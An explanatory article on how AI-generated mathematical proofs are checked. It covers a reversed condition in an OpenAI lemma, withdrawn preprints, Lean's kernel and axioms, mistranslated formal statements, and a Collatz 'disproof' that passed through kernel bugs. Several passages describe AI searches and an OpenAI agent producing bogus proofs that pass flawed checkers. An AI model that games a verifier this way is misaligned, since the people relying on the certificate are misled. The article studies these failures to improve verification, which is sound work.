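An audit of the chapter that month found that the proof of one lemma had a condition reversed. The lemma was true, but its proof was invalid. The auditors gave a counterexample to the faulty step and repaired the proof.

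In a simpler lemma, from *The Exact Communication Threshold for Parallel Repetition* (2026), much can depend on the direction of one condition. Proofs in this field, including OpenAI's, often begin by choosing a small set *S* of copies so that if the players win every copy in *S*, they have at least a 1 − *ε* chance of winning any other given copy, where *ε* is small.

The set starts empty. Whenever some copy has a chance of less than 1 − *ε*, given that the players win everything already in *S*, that copy joins the set. Each addition multiplies the chance of winning everything in *S* by less than 1 − *ε*. But this chance cannot fall below *p*, the chance of winning all *n* copies, so the procedure has to stop after at most

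log(1/*p*) / −log(1 − *ε*)

additions. When it stops, no copy with a chance below 1 − *ε* is left, which is what the lemma claims.

With the condition reversed, copies join the set if their chance is *at least* 1 − *ε*. Suppose that *ε* is 0.1 and that the players always win copy A but win copy B only half of the time. The correct rule adds B and stops, because players who win B are certain to win A too. The reversed rule adds A and stops, but the chance of winning B is still 50%, so the set lacks the property stated in the lemma.

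This mistake is easy to make and to overlook. An author can also state the rule in terms of the chance of losing, which reverses the inequality, because a chance of winning below 1 − *ε* is the same as a chance of losing above *ε*. A writer who changes "losing" to "winning" but forgets to reverse the inequality gets a rule that looks almost the same but has the opposite effect.

Claude Fable's proof of the same theorem could not have exposed the reversed condition, because Fable worked from the problem and had not seen OpenAI's lemma. More models could have proved the theorem this way without anyone noticing the mistake. According to thezvi, OpenAI had also formalized each of its ten arguments in Lean, but Lean checks only the formal version and does not correct the prose.

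The Lean version may have made specialists less inclined to look for errors. The day after the announcement, Yuen (2026), in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, presumed that the proof was correct because it supposedly had a Lean version, but admitted to not yet understanding it. Yuen also criticised the paper for going through routine preparations at length, then introducing the technical crux deep in the text as if it were the obvious thing to do. Yuen would have found this suspicious in an ordinary paper.

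The theorem is still true despite the mistake, but someone who reuses the argument and copies the reversed rule into a proof of a different theorem might end up with a false result.

### Errors that came to light after publication

Six days after posting a proof for the second problem in First Proof's February round, OpenAI conceded that the proof, which it had thought probably correct, was wrong. According to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), staff had set up a back-and-forth between the company's internal model and ChatGPT, partly for verification. OpenAI did not specify which problems this covered, so ChatGPT may not have been used on the faulty proof.

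OpenAI changed its mind because of First Proof's official commentary and analysis by other mathematicians. The people who set the problems already had their own solutions, an advantage that ChatGPT lacked. Someone who has solved a problem knows where the difficulty lies and can turn straight to that part of another proof.

OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts in its October release a day after releasing them. The withdrawals were due to a sign error in one manuscript, and the other two used a construction from that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

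A model that checked one of the dependent manuscripts in isolation could have approved every step and still been wrong about the result. The same risk applies to another paper in the release, a 62-page one that Leech and colleagues describe. It concerns Hilbert's tenth problem for fractions, which asks whether an algorithm can decide if a polynomial equation has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the release, and no one had confirmed either by 10 October. To approve the proof, a checker has to read all three papers or take two of them on trust.

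Leech and colleagues think the 14 repairs OpenAI had made by then are normal for mathematics at the frontier. A repair, such as the one in the parallel repetition chapter, means that the result still holds but the published argument failed. Seventeen corrections are few for a release of this size, but they include only the errors found within four days, when hardly anyone had read the papers. The number will depend on how many people check the papers as well as on how many errors there are.

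### A counterexample that Buzzard had missed

AI checkers can also catch what an expert overlooks. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his blog post *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled* (2026). He is writing a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean and needed the theory of finite flat group schemes, algebraic objects that behave somewhat like finite groups. He gave Fable and ChatGPT some classic papers and had them write an account of the theory together. He read through it and then sent it to Logos for its AI tool to translate into Lean.

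The next day Logos told Buzzard that one of the claims was false and that they had an explicit counterexample. He found that the text had described a standard construction wrongly. Two models had written the passage and an expert had read it without objecting, so a vote would have favoured the false claim by three to one. The counterexample settled the question because Buzzard could check it himself.

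Buzzard was struck that the tool had proved the claim wrong, which he called "a much more powerful statement" than reporting difficulty in following the argument. Such difficulty may be the reader's fault, as it was when strict prompts led models to reject correct proofs. A counterexample leaves much less doubt that the claim is wrong.

Results from Naik and colleagues' twelve error-finding prompts support this distinction. One prompt tells the model to test each lemma on small cases and to reject the proof only if it can give a counterexample. With this prompt, the model missed many errors but very rarely rejected a correct proof. When told to presume the proof wrong, the model caught more errors but also rejected more correct proofs.

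Some researchers now score checkers on their objections instead of their verdicts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses papers with known errors and gives a checker credit only if it names the right place. A checker can still get credit for a wrong objection. If the error is known only to be somewhere in Theorem 1, a checker that blames Proposition 1.1 within it gets credit, although the mistake may be in Proposition 1.2. Someone has to read the objection to rule this out.

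Checking a specific objection usually takes far less work than checking the whole proof. If a model objects that a divisibility step fails for *n* = 12, a reader can test the step with the number 6 and know within a minute whether the objection is sound. If ten models reply only that the proof is correct, the reader still has to check the whole proof.

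## What formal proof checkers add, and what they leave open

A formal proof checker such as Lean removes the need to judge whether an argument is convincing, but people still have to decide whether the theorem it checked is the one they wanted and whether the checker itself works.

### How Lean checks a proof

This short piece of Lean proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

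theorem even_add_even (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hm
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hn
  exact ⟨a + b, by omega⟩
```

The first line defines a natural number *n* as even if it equals 2*k* for some *k*. Next, between the word "theorem" and the first "by", is the formal statement that if *m* and *n* are even, so is *m* + *n*. The rest is the proof, which takes the numbers *a* and *b* for which *m* = 2*a* and *n* = 2*b*, and uses *a* + *b* as the number whose double is *m* + *n*. A built-in arithmetic procedure, omega, confirms that *m* + *n* = 2(*a* + *b*).

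Commands such as "obtain" and "omega" are tactics, small programs that build a complete proof in Lean's core language. The kernel then checks that proof. The handbook *Type Checking in Lean 4* defines the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. Lean FRO, the organisation that develops Lean, writes in *The Lean Language Reference* that bugs in tactics do not threaten the soundness of the system, because the kernel checks whatever a tactic produces. The kernel applies the same check to proofs written by AI models.

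Every proof also depends on axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Lean FRO's *Validating a Lean Proof* lists three standard ones and explains how to print the axioms behind any theorem. If a writer puts the word "sorry" in place of a lemma's proof, a later theorem that uses the lemma still gets the blue ticks that Lean's editor shows beside proved theorems, but the printed list shows the gap as an extra axiom.

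The list of axioms also exposes some fakes. The security company Trail of Bits wrote a few lines of code that Lean's editor marked as a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Its *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that the trick used a bug in a function for cutting up text, and that the kernel was not at fault. Anyone who printed the axioms would have seen one that did not belong.

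Once the kernel has accepted a proof that uses only the permitted axioms, votes among models don't affect whether the formal statement follows. If ten models find the proof unconvincing, either they are wrong or the kernel has a bug, and examining the kernel is the way to find out. If the kernel rejects a proof that ten models approved, the proof still has a gap, but the theorem may be true, since the writer may only have skipped a step.

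Lee (2026), in *(auto)formalization, but why*, words the guarantee carefully: a checked proof establishes the formal statement "relative to the axioms and assumptions used".

### Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Putting mathematics into Lean involves translating both the statement and the proof. Lean's kernel checks that the proof establishes the translated statement, but it cannot check that the translated statement means the same as the original. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, calls this match in meaning the one thing a proof assistant cannot guarantee.

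Suppose someone claims that *x*² is greater than *x* for every number *x* strictly between 0 and 1. This is false, since the square of ½ is ¼. But if the translator declares *x* to be a natural number, the claim becomes a theorem, because no natural number lies strictly between 0 and 1 and so no counterexample exists. The kernel correctly accepts the proof, which only has to show that the conditions on *x* contradict each other.

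A missing condition can cause a similar error. An old problem is to find a box whose edges, face diagonals and long diagonal through the middle all have whole-number lengths. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so a translator who specifies natural numbers but forgets to require that they be positive makes the problem trivial. Edges of 3, 4 and 0 give face diagonals of 5, 3 and 4 and a long diagonal of 5. The formal statement is true and has a one-line proof, but this doesn't solve the original problem, because a box with an edge of length zero is flat.

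A formal statement may not mean what it appears to mean. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) shows that one extra line of code can make the plus sign stand for multiplication. Lean will then accept "1 + 0 = 0", because 1 × 0 is 0. The theorem passes the routine checks, including the one that lists its axioms, and Lean still displays it with a plus sign.

Comparator, a tool that Lean FRO recommends for high-risk cases, stops this trick. Someone writes the statement in a separate, trusted file. Comparator builds the model's proof in isolation, replays it through the kernel and checks that the proved theorem matches the one in the trusted file, where the plus sign has its usual meaning. A mistake in the trusted file would still get through.

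Separate translations of one problem can expose such mistakes if people compare the conditions inside the statements. Proving in Lean that each version implies the other is not enough, because any two theorems imply each other, even if they are about different things. For the box problem, people can check whether exactly the same triples of numbers count as solutions in both versions. The triple 3, 4, 0 counts in only one, which reveals the missing condition. A translator can also prove that at least one object meets all the conditions, which would have been impossible for the natural number between 0 and 1.

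Two models could still make the same translation error. The textbook they work from may not state that the edges of a box are positive, because human readers assume it, and both models may then leave the condition out. Both may also fail to account for one of Lean's conventions, such as that 2 − 3 equals 0 in the natural numbers. If the informal problem is itself wrong, as Erdős's problem 124 was in two of the three papers where he posed it, two faithful translations will match but reproduce the error.

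Checking a result's translation into Lean takes much less reading than checking its proof. OpenAI's ten Astra results fill 249 pages, but noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that only twelve formal statements need to be read. A file in the release lists each statement, its location and the axioms it uses. The file gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", meaning that the reviewers were AI agents, not mathematicians. OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, says that the model that found the arguments also wrote the Lean versions. Any misunderstanding of a problem could therefore have carried over from the argument to the formal statement.

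Short statements can also depend on long definitions. The formal statement of OpenAI's October theorem about the zeros of the zeta function takes nine lines and uses the definition of the function in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Leech and colleagues think this leaves little room for rigging. Many people had used that definition for other purposes and would probably have noticed if it were wrong. If a theorem needs twenty new definitions, the reader has to check each of them for mistakes.

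### The Collatz episode

In July 2026 the checker itself failed. The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

On 25 July Ramana Kumar published a supposed disproof in Lean, produced with AI assistance. Lean's kernel accepted it, as did a week-old version of Nanoda, a checker that Chris Bailey had written separately in another programming language. In *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, skybrian quotes the Lean developers, who traced the result to two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction, from which any statement follows, and reported it on 28 July. The developers had a fix ready an hour later.

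Lean FRO's release notes, *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warned that Comparator had not protected against the bug. Nanoda's developers had fixed their own bug a week before the report on Lean's, so an up-to-date Nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar believed the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the report about Nanoda. Another developer, Joachim Breitner, suggested instead that models had recently become strong enough to find such bugs.

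In March Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, had argued that it is much harder to get a false proof past several kernels than past one. A June talk by Lean FRO (2026) added that disagreements between independent kernels expose bugs that neither kernel would have revealed alone. The Collatz episode does not undermine de Moura's argument for accidental faults. If two kernels each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a thousand, for unrelated reasons, then both will accept about one in a million proofs that contain accidental mistakes.

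That calculation fails if someone has selected the proof because it passes. Anyone searching for an invalid proof that both kernels accept needs to find only one, however rare they are. Adding kernels makes the search harder, though stronger AI models make it easier. A system that tries millions of variations and keeps whatever passes is also searching for bugs, even if no one intends to deceive. Lean FRO's guide to validation therefore puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones.

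More bugs were found within weeks, some by OpenAI's internal models. Lean FRO's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the notes for a 21 August release, describes several that could have let the official kernel accept a contradiction. An OpenAI agent had built two bogus proofs on one of these bugs, and Nanoda rejected both. Nanoda was also unaffected by a fault in how Lean manages memory, but it accepted a bogus proof based on another of the bugs.

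A third checker, lean4lean, shared the July bug because the relevant part of it was a port of the official kernel's code, but the developers believe it was free of the August bug that Nanoda missed. Running the current versions of all three would therefore probably have caught both bugs, though no single one would have. Lean FRO now compares such checkers in its *Lean Kernel Arena*, which runs them on a collection of valid and invalid proofs and ranks them first by how many invalid ones they accept.

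This casts little doubt on ordinary Lean proofs. The July bug could do harm only if someone bypassed the part of Lean that normally prepares a proof for the kernel, because that part would have caught the fault. Old proofs are also easy to recheck with a repaired kernel, which takes only computing time. Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?*, a blog post about the episode, notes that people have found similar bugs in many other proof checkers, including Isabelle, which is older than Lean.

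### A counterexample that anyone can check

Five days before the false Collatz disproof, Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. Verifying it does not require trusting any proof checker's kernel. Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the answer.

The conjecture is about polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length using only addition and multiplication. One example sends (*x*, *y*) to (*x* + *y*², *y*), and the polynomial map that sends (*u*, *v*) to (*u* − *v*², *v*) undoes it. The Jacobian determinant, calculated from a map's derivatives, measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point. It is 1 everywhere for this example. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes the original.

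With one variable, the determinant is the derivative. The map from *x* to *x*² cannot be undone, because it sends both 1 and −1 to 1, but its derivative, 2*x*, is not constant. A counterexample has to send different points to the same place while keeping the determinant constant.

The new map does this in three dimensions. Its determinant is −2 everywhere, but it sends three different points to the same point, so it has no inverse. Checking this means calculating nine derivatives, combining them into the determinant, and substituting the three points into the map. A patient student could do it on paper, and computer algebra software can do it immediately.

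Formal proofs in Lean appeared on the day of the announcement. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, describe another in Isabelle, produced with some help from AI. Besides verifying the calculation, they guarded against errors in translation by proving that the nine formulas they had entered as derivatives are the derivatives of the map. They also showed that multiplying the map's first output by −½ changes the determinant from −2 to 1, and that adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. They make no claim about two dimensions.

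As with Lander and Parkin's equation, finding the map again would not make the result more certain, because a reader would check the second discovery with the same calculation as the first.

### How many results have certificates

Most AI results are much harder to check by hand, so it matters how many have a complete Lean proof, or certificate. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the 372 results in OpenAI's October release have one, or about 156. Actu Alt Plus' *OpenAI et les maths* (2026), a French news article, gives 162 of the 722 manuscripts, or 22%. The percentages differ mainly because many results span more than one manuscript.

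The rest of the release has to be checked by ordinary reading. In its description of the files, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warns that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". A wrong sign, like the one that led OpenAI to withdraw three manuscripts, would normally stop a Lean proof from passing. But according to Leech and colleagues, nobody had confirmed by 10 October that the formal statements matched the original problems, so even the proofs for the 42% were known to establish only the formal statements.

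The share has probably risen since. OpenAI promised in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* to add more formal proofs as it obtained them, and producing them has become much quicker. Lee recalls the Liquid Tensor Experiment, in which Peter Scholze asked in December 2020 for help confirming one of his proofs. A team of more than a dozen people finished the Lean version in July 2022. Armstrong (2026) describes in *Autoformalization is now very easy* how he and his collaborators used AI over three weeks to put several research papers into Lean. His 145-page paper with Vlad Vicol took about 36 hours and came to 270,000 lines. A well-known theorem on the Navier–Stokes equations took about 48 hours and came to 414,000 lines.

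Companies now often release a Lean proof with the result. Lean FRO lists one for Anthropic's August results on the zeta function and one for a September theorem on gaps between primes that GPT-6 Astra helped prove. The zeta function proof also passed Comparator.

### What a partial certificate covers

A Lean proof may cover only part of what a paper claims, as with GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to the hypergraph problem. *FrontierMath Ramsey Hypergraphs in Lean*, a project of about 6,300 lines, proves the lower bound, meaning that the new construction reaches a certain number of points. Unlike Epoch AI's grading program, the proof covers every *n*.

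Brian and Larson's original paper proved an upper bound, which shows that no hypergraph can do much better than the model's construction. The two bounds together give a precise formula for how the largest possible number of points grows. But the Lean project leaves out the upper bound. If Brian and Larson's proof of it were wrong, the model's construction would still improve on theirs, but the claim that it is close to the best possible would be unsupported. OpenAI's Lean proof about the permanent similarly leaves out border circuits.

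A certificate can also be partial because it assumes a result without proving it. Research papers routinely cite theorems from other papers, and someone who formalizes such a paper in Lean can either prove a cited theorem too or write it into the formal statement as an assumption. If it is assumed, the kernel confirms only that the new theorem follows if the cited one is true. The list of axioms does not include such assumptions, so a reader has to look for them in the statement itself.

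Assuming a cited theorem instead of proving it saves a great deal of work. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's unit-distance proof became so much longer in Lean mainly because it used one deep theorem that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. The paper could cite that theorem in a sentence, but the Lean version had to prove it from scratch.
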